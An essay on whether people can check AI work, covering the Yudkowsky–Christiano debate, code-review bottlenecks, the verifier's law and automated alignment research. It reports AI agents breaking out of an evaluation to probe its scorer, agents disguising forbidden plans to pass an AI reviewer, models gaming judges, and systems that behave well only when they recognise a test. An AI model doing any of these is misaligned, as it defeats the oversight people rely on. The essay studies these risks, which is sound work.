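The system can still choose whether to answer. If it were able to answer 20 questions, it could produce any of $2^{20}$ patterns of answers and silences, or about a million. It might use them to steer people towards questions that served its own ends. The author calls this a potentially fatal problem. One suggested defence is to commit in advance to a strategy that sets each next question based on the answers so far. The author admits that this could be a severe handicap if people cannot devise such a strategy for a pivotal act.

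The author's own ratings of what such a machine could do are modest.

| Use | Could the machine do it? | Would it be pivotal? |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems, designing software and hardware, finding security flaws | Pretty clearly | Probably not |
| Designing better AI | Probably | No |
| Making AI systems easier to understand | Unclear | Maybe |
| Designing tiny machines that can build things | Unclear | Clearly |

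The author is fairly confident about the uses that would not be pivotal and unsure about the others, which is roughly what Yudkowsky would predict. But "unclear" is much weaker than his claim that no checkable pivotal output exists. The laws of physics are mathematical, so someone might specify a useful machine precisely enough. They would then have to explain why a design that met the specification's standard of safety would also be safe in the world, and the objection about untraceable effects would apply again.

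### Whether a single output has to be enough

In his 2022 reply to "AGI Ruin", Christiano rejected the search for a pivotal act. He thought AI could reduce the danger through many contributions, none of which had to be decisive. It could help researchers understand and align later systems. It could also demonstrate the risks to neutral parties such as legislators, or close off easy ways for a hostile AI system to gain power, for example by fixing security flaws.

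Yudkowsky thinks such measures are far too weak. In the essay for MIRI, he grants that it would be "cool" to have GPT-4 improve public debate by making scientifically literate arguments on Twitter, but says this would not stop another company from destroying the world a few months later.

Several of the DeepMind researchers sided with Christiano. They agreed that somebody has to end the period of acute danger, but most disagreed that this takes a single dramatic act by a small group. One suggested using AGI to explain the risks, devise better regulation and persuade people to adopt stronger restrictions. Another thought that a strategy people could understand, carried out at human speed, would probably be enough. Some accepted that no weak act could be pivotal if "pivotal" meant sudden and decisive, so they disagreed with Yudkowsky partly about what needs to be done rather than what people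 can check.

Christiano also argued that AI systems will do a lot of useful work before they become able to overpower people. The DeepMind researchers considered it an open question whether AI systems would learn to help with alignment before or after they learned advanced deception. About a year after the survey, one of them thought deception was lagging a bit behind, but warned that this could change.

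By 2026, lc was impressed by how well Christiano's expectations had held up. Companies were training models on many short tasks, and researchers were using them as tools in close collaboration, much as Christiano had predicted. This supports his view that useful help comes early, but it does not show that the help will be enough or that people will notice when the danger begins.

A commenter on lc's essay illustrated this last worry with the function $\max(x, 0)$, which is zero for every negative $x$ and then rises. If AI systems are at −50 and advance by one unit a month, their danger stays at zero for 50 months and then starts to climb. Capability grows steadily the whole time, but people would see more than four years of harmless models and have no warning. Real dangers probably appear less abruptly, since models can attempt things they are not yet good at, but a smooth rise in ability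 still does not guarantee a smooth rise in danger.

Christiano's remaining reply is that research is much easier to check than to produce, so people could use its outputs without trusting the producer. He also needs the other two replies, because checkable research helps only if it adds up to enough to prevent disaster and if AI systems can do it before they are able to take over. Yudkowsky could therefore agree with Christiano about checking research and still expect disaster.

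### Where the optimists skip a step

The published survey of DeepMind researchers includes two of their comments on point 30. One rejects the idea of a pivotal act, and the other reads, in full, "Disagree (verification easier than generation)". The second comment may stand for a longer argument, but as written it does not contradict Yudkowsky. He denies that people can check any output powerful enough to save the world, and checking such an output could be easier than producing it but still too hard for people.

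Another mistake is to conclude that people can check an output because they can check one of its properties. Engineers might test a GPU-destroying machine on a GPU in a sealed laboratory and confirm that it works. But they also need to know that it destroys nothing else, and for that they would have to consider everything it might encounter outside. People could make the same mistake with the proposal to ask mathematical questions. A verifier can guarantee that a design meets its specification, but they might take this as a guarantee that the design is safe.

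lc's argument about security research depends on a condition that is easy to miss. lc says that people could follow what AI systems do "if it were economic" for the systems to explain it as they went. In practice it often isn't. Suppose an AI agent takes 3,000 steps overnight and a programmer needs one minute to understand each. She would need 50 hours to review a single night's work. She could follow any step she looked at, but she will probably run a few tests and go on to something else. That may be a sensible use of her time, but it leaves most of the work unchecked. If the agent is hostile, it matters what she actually reads, and her ability to understand the rest does not protect her.

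### What happens before the answer arrives

Running an AI system can be unsafe even if its answers can be checked perfectly. A proof assistant can confirm that a proof is valid, but it doesn't check what the system did to computers, people or money while looking for the proof. Most of Alice's precautions, such as the chamber on the Moon and the layers of simulation, are meant to control the system itself.

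In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated for a cybersecurity evaluation took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

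## What transformative work requires, task by task

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how to end the danger from unsafe AI. Many people who expect AI to transform the world are thinking instead of benefits such as cheap medical care or economic growth on the scale of the industrial revolution. Both kinds of work are transformative, but an argument about one may not hold for the other.

Growth adds up many separate improvements, so it can survive a lot of failures. If a country's firms adopt 1,000 AI-designed improvements and 50 turn out to be useless, they still benefit from the other 950. Ending the danger is different because one failure can undo everything. Suppose 20 organisations could each build an AI system that kills everyone, and some measure has an independent 95% chance of stopping each of them. The chance that it stops all 20 is

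$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

A failure rate of 5% costs the firms very little but leaves a 64% chance of disaster.

Checkable outputs might transform the economy even if Yudkowsky is right that none of them would end the danger. Proof that AI makes firms richer would be weak evidence that it makes anyone safer. Growth could add to the danger by helping more organisations afford powerful AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* cites a calculation by the economist Charles Jones in which even explosive growth does not make up for a small risk of human extinction, because extra money matters less to people who already have a lot. The exception is AI that greatly lowers death rates.

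### Verdicts on seven kinds of work

For each kind of work, the table gives a judgment on whether its main value depends on outputs that people could not have produced, or on outputs that people cannot check. The judgments apply to individual outputs. Answering customer emails therefore counts as work people can do, because any competent clerk could answer one, even though no team could answer ten million overnight.

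| Work | Needs outputs people could not produce? | Needs outputs people cannot check? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary office work | No | No |
| Software | No | No, except perhaps for security (disputed) |
| Mathematics | Yes, for famous open problems | No |
| Drugs and materials | Sometimes | No, but checking can take years |
| AI research and development | Disputed | Disputed |
| Long-range policy and strategy | Disputed | Disputed |
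| Stopping others from building unsafe AI | Disputed | Disputed |

A firm gains if AI prepares its tax return for a tenth of the usual price, even though an accountant could have prepared the same return and can check it. Most software is similar, but its security is harder to check because an adversarial producer may have hidden a flaw.

Mathematics is the clearest case of valuable outputs that people can check but could not have produced in the same time. But superhuman work is not necessarily transformative. The Navier–Stokes proof, for example, has no immediate practical consequences.

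AI can add a lot of value in drug development just by proposing better candidates. If one in ten drugs that enter trials works, a company needs ten trials on average to find one that works. If AI raised the share to one in five, the company would need only five trials, and nobody would have to change how they check a drug. Each trial would still take years, though, so the benefits would arrive slowly.

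Developers can check many ideas for improving an AI system by training a small model and seeing whether its test scores rise. They do not need to understand why an idea works, so AI might greatly speed up AI development with outputs that humans can check. This conclusion is disputed because what works in a small model may fail in a large one, and higher scores do not show that a model is safe.

People cannot check a hundred-year national plan, but governments may not need one. They could get much of the value of good policy from steps that they can judge within a few years and reverse, such as a new way of paying hospitals. AI could help by costing the options and finding out what other countries have tried, work that civil servants could do themselves if they had more staff. But governments cannot reverse some of their most important decisions, such as whether to go to war, or try them on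 a small scale.

People could also check some of the work of stopping others from building unsafe AI. For example, engineers could test a detector for large training runs in data centres where they already know what is running. But whether all these measures together are enough depends on every organisation that might build unsafe AI, and nobody can safely find out by letting one try.

Opinions on the disputed rows tend to go together. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that Christiano thinks checking solutions is generally "easy", not just easier than producing them. When Wentworth works out what he would think about AI if he shared this one belief, he ends up agreeing with Christiano about most things. Two people who seem to disagree about AI policy may therefore actually disagree about how easy it is to check solutions.

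### When the checkers run out of time

AI could transform the economy even if people could already do and evaluate every task it performs, because it could do those tasks cheaply and in huge quantities. The time people have for checking would then limit how much AI work they could use. Suppose an accountant takes five hours to prepare a tax return and half an hour to check one. If AI prepares the returns and she only checks them, she can handle ten times as many. A better AI system would raise this number only if its returns were quicker to check or good enough that she could skip checking some.

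*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that ran into this limit. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set the goal of doubling engineers' output within a year with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before anyone adds them to the program.

He et al. analysed the records of 802 developers. The average active developer's monthly pull requests about doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not account for all of this increase. The study's main estimate, based on comparing developers with their colleagues in the same month, was that AI had raised output by 46%.

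The company's pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

The change is larger than these percentages show, because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 there were about 310 in April 2026, and the number that no person had reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without a comment.

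This is good evidence that human checking did not keep up, and that the company responded by checking less rather than producing less. It is weaker evidence about what the company lost. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But that measure misses flaws that nobody noticed. The AI reviewers may have done the job well, or the human reviewers may never have caught much, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The company also had unlimited AI tools and many new projects, so its gains are probably larger than most firms should expect.

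Light review is common elsewhere too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, 79% of the accepted pull requests that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. At these organisations, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI more than how reviewers treat AI-written code.

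### From code to finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines how much of the extra code reaches users. It compares more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a finished version for users.

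| What developers produced | Output with AI, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The two figures are not quite comparable, because only the commit figure includes agents that work alone, which cannot release software. Without these agents, commits still rose by about 140%.

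Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage of the work combines the previous stage's output with effort at the current stage. If AI multiplies the previous stage's output by $A$ and human effort stays the same, then

$$\frac{\text{new output}}{\text{old output}} = \left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Here $\theta$ measures how much the stage depends on the previous stage's output. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily more of that output can make up for a shortage of human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate that $\sigma$ is 0.25, so $\rho$ is −3. If $\theta$ is ½, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

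Human effort in this model includes design and coordination as well as review, so the estimate does not show how much of the bottleneck is checking. Developers might be releasing only slightly more software because they lack good ideas, or because their users do not want a new version every week. Weak demand may be part of the problem, and faster checking would not fix it. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of them.

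### The economics of verification

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu base a theory of the economy on the shortage of people to check AI's work. They sort tasks into four zones by comparing the cost of automating a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. They expect automation to keep getting cheaper as computing improves, while verification stays expensive because it takes human time and experience.

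| | People can afford to verify it | People cannot afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

They are most worried about the runaway risk zone, where a firm can profit from unchecked AI work because other people bear much of the harm if it goes wrong. They also expect fewer people to be good at checking. Junior staff learn to recognise mistakes by doing routine work, and firms are giving that work to AI.

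In the model, AI work adds to production only if somebody verifies it:

$$\text{measurable work} = \text{human work} + s_v \times \text{AI work}$$

where $s_v$ is the share that people can verify. If AI does the equivalent of 1,000 hours of work and people can verify 5% of it, only 50 hours count. The rest uses up resources and adds hidden risk.

This assumption is too strong, because unchecked work can still be good. If an AI system fills in 99% of forms correctly, a firm that checks none of them still gets that 99%. Demirer and colleagues similarly assume that, except in fully automated stages, AI output is useless until a person reviews it. Neither model is therefore evidence that unchecked work has no value. The software company that He and colleagues studied accepted many changes that no person had reviewed, without any obvious collapse in quality.

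The two models also differ on whether human effort sets a ceiling. Catalini and his co-authors combine verified AI work and human judgement in a formula with no upper limit, and they say they chose it partly because it is easy to work with. If the two inputs are weighted equally, a hundredfold increase in verified AI work raises effective labour tenfold. With the elasticity that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software, the same increase would raise effective labour by only about 26%.

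It is therefore unclear whether checkable work alone could transform the economy. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* cites a 2025 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, far less than an industrial revolution would. He expects the true figure to be below 0.53%, because AI has trouble learning tasks that have no objective measure of success. Other economists have models in which AI automates most tasks, including research, and growth becomes explosive unless some essential task, which could be checking, still depends on people.

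### The verifier's law

The difficulty of checking may also determine which tasks AI learns to do. In 2025 Wei proposed the "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He added that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify.

Wei bases his reasoning on reinforcement learning, in which an AI system attempts a task many times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. He thinks this works best when everyone agrees on what a good solution is and the check takes seconds, can handle many attempts at once and closely tracks real quality. It also helps if the check can rank attempts instead of just passing or failing them. One of his examples is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons with sides of length one. A computer can instantly measure any proposed arrangement and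 compare it with the last one.

Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, describes this as whether an AI system can practise a task, which requires being able to start over and make many attempts. This is stricter than requiring that people can check the result. A clinical trial can show whether a drug works, but no system can practise on a million clinical trials.

The law is a useful rule of thumb with clear exceptions. The factors of a large number are easy to check, but a wrong guess gives no hint of how close it was, so a system that never guesses correctly has nothing to learn from. Conversely, models learned to write decent essays by imitating human ones, even though nobody has an exact test for a good essay.

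People can also make more tasks checkable. *Veritas* (2026) describes a tool that uses an AI system to write automatic checks, because most tasks collected from real-world use come without them. On a set of command-line tasks, the AI-written checks mostly erred by rejecting correct solutions, while the official checks more often accepted wrong ones. Accepting wrong solutions is usually worse in training, since it rewards the system for its mistakes.

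*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports an automatic check that agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. Such a check is very useful for tasks whose results people can judge, such as booking a flight. If people cannot judge the output, a check that agrees with them will make the same mistakes they do.

Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that writers will soon attach a checklist to their documents showing which claims AI systems have verified. One item on his example checklist is whether the central idea is new. That item would be hard to trust, because confirming that an idea is new, like ruling out plagiarism, requires an open-ended search.

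### How much work AI can practise

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) comes closest to estimating how much work is checkable. It uses AI models to rate 17,951 tasks from American occupations on how easily developers could train AI to do them. Tasks that require a body, 43.9% of those with a valid score, received zero. The models rated the others on eight qualities, including whether there is a clear way to check the work and whether a computer can simulate the task.

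Data entry clerks scored highest, at 76 out of 100. Computing and mathematical jobs averaged 56, office and administrative jobs 53, and construction jobs 8. Across all the tasks, verification was one of the two lowest-scoring qualities, while producing something that people can inspect was one of the highest. Much office work therefore produces a document that anyone can read but is hard to mark right or wrong.

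These scores do not measure how much work people can check. Dishwashers scored zero, though anyone can see whether a plate is clean. The ratings also come from AI models. Three models gave similar rankings, but that does not show that the rankings are right.

### Which skills carry over

If the verifier's law is roughly right, the early gains from AI should come mostly in work with good automatic checks. Wei expects AI to have a "jagged edge" and be much better at tasks that are easy to verify. Karpathy similarly thinks creative and strategic tasks lag behind mathematics and programming. This pattern would be somewhat reassuring, because people would get the most help where they could best check it and would still make the long-range plans themselves.

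Test scores can make AI look more capable overall than it is, because tests can only include tasks that somebody can mark. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) likens predicting automation from such tests to searching under a streetlight. Its example is GDPval, a set of realistic job tasks that OpenAI built with help from hundreds of experts.

However, AI may carry skills from checkable work into work that nobody can check. Kim's *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes problems that come with their own check from collections of related problems with known answers. Developers can train a system on thousands of competition problems with an answer key, then give it a research question that has none. Karpathy says that for tasks without a check, developers have to hope that skills transfer or fall back on weaker methods such as imitation.

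The system might carry over to a new task either skill at the work or only skill at passing checks. Suppose developers train an AI system to run simulated companies, reward it for each company's profit after one year, and then ask it for a thirty-year plan for a real company. The plan may be excellent if the system has learned how companies succeed, but it may slowly ruin the company if the system has learned to raise short-term profit by cutting maintenance and research. The system could have earned the same rewards in training either way, and the company's directors might find both plans equally convincing.

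There is some evidence for both kinds of learning. Models trained on checkable problems went on to prove theorems that nobody had proved before, so they had learned more than the answers in an answer key. But Wang's small models learned to satisfy an AI judge while getting fewer answers right, and METR thought OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their evaluation's scorer worked. All these cases involved a check, so none shows what a system will do without one.

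*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) cites a finding that models can improve themselves at sudoku but not at recalling facts, which suggests that AI systems cannot master every task by checking their own work. A model can check a sudoku grid by applying the rules, but to check a fact from memory it needs the same knowledge it needed to answer. If long-range strategy is more like recalling facts in this respect, a system will not get much better at it by checking its own plans.

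Uneven progress could be good for the economy and still bad for safety. Firms can use AI for bookkeeping and programming while they wait for it to get better at strategy. But some of the work of building more capable AI is also easy to check, because developers can measure whether a new model scores higher on tests. AI could therefore speed up the arrival of dangerous systems before it helps much in deciding what to do about them. How serious this is depends largely on whether people can check alignment research as easily as test scores.

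## Alignment research as the disputed case

People who don't know how to make an AI system trustworthy might get an untrusted one to do the research for them. This works only if they can tell good alignment research from bad. If they can't, they first need a trustworthy AI system, which is what they were trying to build. Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano therefore depends on whether people can evaluate alignment research.

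### Leike's plan

Jan Leike has bet that humans can evaluate alignment research done by AI. His *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) lists three parts of the approach at OpenAI, where he then worked: training on human feedback, AI help for human evaluators, and automated alignment research. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, covers the team he later co-led there with Ilya Sutskever. The team gave itself four years to solve alignment for superintelligent AI. It planned to build a trustworthy AI researcher about as good as a human one, then use it to solve the rest of the problem.

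In a 2022 post, Leike called an aligned AI that can do alignment research a "minimal viable product" for alignment. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that this is a better target than an aligned superintelligence. Anyone who could build an aligned superintelligence could also build an aligned researcher of human ability, so the smaller goal is no harder, and it may be achievable even if the larger one is not.

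Leike claims in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that evaluation is easier than generation in academic research, including alignment research. He does not claim that this is true of every task. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a signature is genuine, for example. His plan needs both this comparative claim and the absolute claim that humans can evaluate alignment research.

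### The exchange under Leike's post

Wentworth objected that if developers select research that looks good to reviewers, they also select research that fools reviewers. Christiano replied that how much this matters depends on the field. He thought recognising good work was far easier than producing it in mathematics, physics and computer science, but not much easier in fields where everything rests on complicated judgements. He put alignment somewhere in the middle.

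Wentworth thought the difference was that evaluation is easy in fields that already have robust definitions of what they study, and alignment doesn't have them yet. Christiano answered that recognising a robust definition is much easier than inventing one.

Christiano illustrates his view with cryptography, an example both sides used. He thinks recognising a good cipher is easier than designing one, and recognising an attack is easier than finding it. He also thinks it is easier to recognise a good argument that the formal definition of security has missed something, or a better definition, than to come up with either. A reviewer who can judge each idea and criticism as it comes up does not have to see at a glance whether a whole proposal is right.

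Another commenter asked how people had learned to recognise good ciphers. AES, the standard cipher for much of the world's data, came after decades of work on the attacks a cipher has to resist. The commenter guessed that designing AES with this knowledge took perhaps a tenth of the effort of acquiring it. Nobody can yet prove that AES is secure. This history is a good reason to expect that learning to judge alignment research will take a lot of work. It is a weaker objection to Christiano than it looks, because cryptographers can use what they learned on every later cipher.

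Christiano also pointed out that if people cannot evaluate alignment proposals, human researchers face the same problem, since they could not convince anyone to adopt a good one. The same commenter feared instead that informal arguments with hidden flaws convince people too easily. Someone else added that people judging a colleague's proposal rely on the colleague's honesty. A human proposal may contain mistakes, but its author probably did not choose it for its ability to fool reviewers.

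### Does evaluation help before it is nearly perfect?

Wentworth tried to show by counting that most convincing proposals would be bad. Among the ten-page documents that would look like good alignment proposals to a reviewer, only some would be good, and each complicated extra requirement shrinks the number exponentially. Another commenter used illustrative figures of $2^{200}$ proposals that look promising and $2^{100}$ that are right. A proposal chosen at random from the promising ones would then have a one in $2^{100}$ chance of being right, or about one in $10^{30}$. The commenter thought a longer review would help, but guessed that $2^{150}$ proposals would still persuade Christiano after five years of thought, and only about one in $10^{15}$ of those would be right.

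Christiano replied that the same argument would apply to human proposals, since people also write documents that other people find convincing. Wentworth said that people can observe their own thinking as they write, so they can rely on how they reached a proposal, not just on how it looks. Christiano then said the argument implied that evaluation is no easier than generation until the evaluator is "basically perfect", which he considered obviously wrong. Wentworth agreed that they had found the crux of their disagreement.

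The arithmetic of checking explains how each of them could find his own view obvious. As before, let $g$ be the share of proposals that are good, and let $a$ and $b$ be the shares of good and bad proposals that the checker accepts. Among accepted proposals,

$$\frac{\text{good}}{\text{bad}} = \frac{g}{1-g} \times \frac{a}{b}$$

If 5% of proposals are good, raising $a/b$ from 9 to 900 increases the share of accepted proposals that are good from 32% to 98%. In that case, better checking helps at every step, as Christiano says. If only one in $2^{100}$ is good, the same change brings the share to only about one in $10^{27}$, so the checker seems useless until it is nearly perfect, as Wentworth says.

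The counting argument assumes that the producer picks convincing documents at random. Researchers don't work that way, and neither do language models that have learned from human research. But training a model to win approval could both lower $g$ and raise $b$, which would bring the real case closer to Wentworth's. One commenter suggested training the model to imitate existing alignment research instead, which would remove the reward for fooling reviewers, though the model might not get much better than the people it imitates.

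Leike joined the discussion and conceded that unaided people would probably accept some bad proposals, though he was not certain. Rejecting good ones matters less, because the AI system can always write more. He was pretty optimistic about people who have AI systems to point out flaws. His plan therefore depends on critiques and debate, which have so far given mixed results in experiments.

### One property is enough

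In a later discussion, Wentworth denied claiming that most important properties are hard to check. His argument against leaving alignment work to AI requires only one hard-to-check property, provided that people's survival depends on it. People might confirm many other properties of a system and still be unable to use it, just as an inspector who has tested every part of a bridge except its foundations should not open it to traffic.

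This argument is sound if "hard to check" means that every way of getting evidence about the property is hard. An obvious candidate for such a property is whether a system would still behave well if it could take over. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* points out that nobody can safely test this by giving a system the power to do serious harm and watching what it does.

But a property that is hard to check today may become easier to check. AI researchers could develop better methods for detecting a model's hidden aims, and people could test these methods on models they had deliberately given hidden aims. They would then be judging the method rather than the dangerous system directly. Wentworth has to show that no testable method could reveal enough about the property to rule this out. His household examples show only that people miss faults when they don't know what to look for,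 and finding out what to look for is part of the research people want to delegate.

### Passing the work to AI

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that people could eventually hand the whole alignment problem to AI. Yudkowsky asked how, in Clymer's plan, people who cannot tell good alignment arguments from bad ones would get an AI system they can justifiably trust to report good ones. He imagined a funder that holds essay contests on what it has got wrong about AI risk, with judges who always give the prize to someone who says the risk is even smaller than the funder thinks. An AI system trained on these verdicts would learn to be reassuring. More contests would not help, since the judges would make the same mistake in each.

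Clymer agreed that teaching an AI system to repeat people's current opinions about alignment would work badly, and wanted to teach it how people improve their opinions instead. Developers would train it mostly on tasks that a computer can mark, then further on tasks that are hard to check. They would watch whether it revised its opinions in response to evidence as sensibly as the most reasonable people do. If it did, and was not faking good behaviour, Clymer expected that letting it think for a long time would work about as well as letting people do so.

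A critic asked why anyone should expect good performance on tasks with answers to carry over to a question without one. He also objected to Clymer's example, in which many copies of a researcher, each working for three months, together match one researcher working for six months. He said that some calculations have to happen in order, and that when the research organisation Ought tried roughly this experiment with people, it "did not work at all". Clymer replied that he had chosen the scheme because it was easy to discuss, and that he expected AI systems to find better ones.

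Clymer's answer avoids part of Yudkowsky's objection, because people who cannot tell which side of an argument is right can often tell that someone is ignoring evidence. But they would still have to recognise good reasoning about alignment, and the contest judges presumably thought the winning essays were well reasoned.

### Three ways to check alignment research

Carlsmith divides alignment research by how people can check it, whereas much of this argument treats it as a single kind of work. The last column of the table assigns examples from the debate to his categories.

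| Class | How people check it | Alignment research of this kind | Examples from the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | See whether a score improves | Making models flatter users less often | Clymer's automatically marked tasks |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Finding that models trained to write insecure code also misbehave in other ways | Christiano's theories in physics and attacks on ciphers; Wentworth's air conditioner |
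| Conceptual research | Think about it and argue | Theories of what an agent is; overall plans for safety | Yudkowsky's essay contest; the best refrigerator by a person's long-term values |

The classes depend on how people check a piece of work, not on how much thought it took. Relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because physicists could test its predictions. Work can also move between classes. At first, people could only argue about whether AI systems would fake good behaviour, but they could run experiments once models became capable enough.

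Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about the first two classes, because people have a good record of judging normal science, and experiments on AI models are unusually quick and give researchers full access to the models. He thinks people have a much weaker record in conceptual fields such as philosophy and futurism, where disagreements can last for centuries. A commenter thought he should have dropped the classes and discussed only how easy work is to check. Carlsmith agreed that ease of checking is what ultimately matters, but he wanted to explain why some work is easier to check.

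Separating normal science from conceptual work resolves some of the disagreement. Christiano's best examples are normal science, while Yudkowsky's contest is conceptual, so each could be right about his own examples. They would still disagree about how much conceptual work safety requires and whether people can get AI to do it well.

Carlsmith expects alignment research to require some research that isn't empirical. He proposes automating the empirical research first and using it to improve how people check the rest. For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI system's training, then test whether physicists from other fields can reach the same results with the system's help. They could also apply Leike's test with planted flaws to philosophical arguments. These experiments are sensible, but they would be less informative about mistakes that no philosopher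 knows how to plant, and a system deliberately hiding its abilities or aims could distort the results.

### Putting the pieces together

Someone eventually has to combine the research into a judgement about whether a new system is safe to use. Carlsmith considers that judgement at least partly conceptual, even if it rests entirely on experiments. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains how the judgement can be badly wrong even when every study is correct.

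Suppose ten different tests each have a 90% chance of exposing a dangerous system. If they fail independently, the chance that a dangerous system passes all ten is $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the system can recognise tests and behaves well in all of them. The chance that it passes all ten is then at least 5%, which is 500 million times higher. Even if every test is run correctly, it is a mistake to treat the ten results as independent evidence.

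The institute's researchers expect automation to make this worse. Copies of one model share training data and blind spots, so their studies are more likely to share mistakes, and there will be far more studies to combine. AI systems may also make mistakes that human reviewers would not think to look for. For example, an AI system doing research might put a test of whether a model is scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model would learn from the filename that it was being tested. In other sciences, later work usually exposes a bad judgement, but in alignment research people might discover it only after releasing a misaligned system.

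This objection holds even if the AI system is not trying to deceive anyone. It also applies to human researchers, who share assumptions and have to make the same judgement. It is therefore a reason to distrust a confident safety assessment from either source, and to expect an AI's assessment to be harder to correct.

### Ten failures that researchers can measure

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested AI agents on "number go up" research, in which the goal is to improve a measured score. They chose ten faults that had standard tests, such as deception, flattery and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train it out of a small open model. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, received its scores and tried again,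 for up to 48 hours.

For each test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the agents had closed:

$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

A model that went from 60% to 70% on a test would have closed a quarter of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on three to five tests. Shares of 40%, 20% and 10% would give a score of 20%. If any share was zero or below, the score was zero, so an agent could not succeed by doing well on one test and ignoring another. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one test for each fault hidden from the agents.

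On all ten faults, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The improvements also held in models up to 4.7 times as large, and in most of the longer conversations in which an AI auditor tried to provoke the fault. But the fixes were far from complete. In two runs on flattery with the full set of tools, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

For the comparison with people, twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people had proposed one, after an average of 6.4 hours. This is less impressive than it sounds because the people could not see a score and try again, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues accept both points and do not treat this as a direct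 comparison.

They also confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents had resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, but some tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the AI reviewer. Chen and colleagues did not report any methods from these 39 attempts. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 did the final checking and may have missed some of the agents' tricks, so the true rate could be higher.

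This is strong evidence that AI can do useful alignment research when people have already decided how to score it, but weak evidence that people can judge alignment research in general, because the hard judgement went into choosing the tests. When the agents trained against only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others. People could see this because they had other tests, but as Chen and colleagues point out, they would have no test for a fault that nobody has thought of.

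### Two research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research closer to normal science. They gave the agents the main question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, which bears on alignment. The other was about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model credit, and separate computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers.

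The two projects scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, but had trouble with judgement. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways to detect changed data, failed, and concluded that no method of that type could work. Both finished with more than half of their credit unspent. A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same problems.

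The reviewers may have been harsh because they knew that AI had written the papers and because they had their own answers to the same questions. Some of the study's leaders also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But the faults were so plain that neither bias is likely to explain the verdicts. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail.

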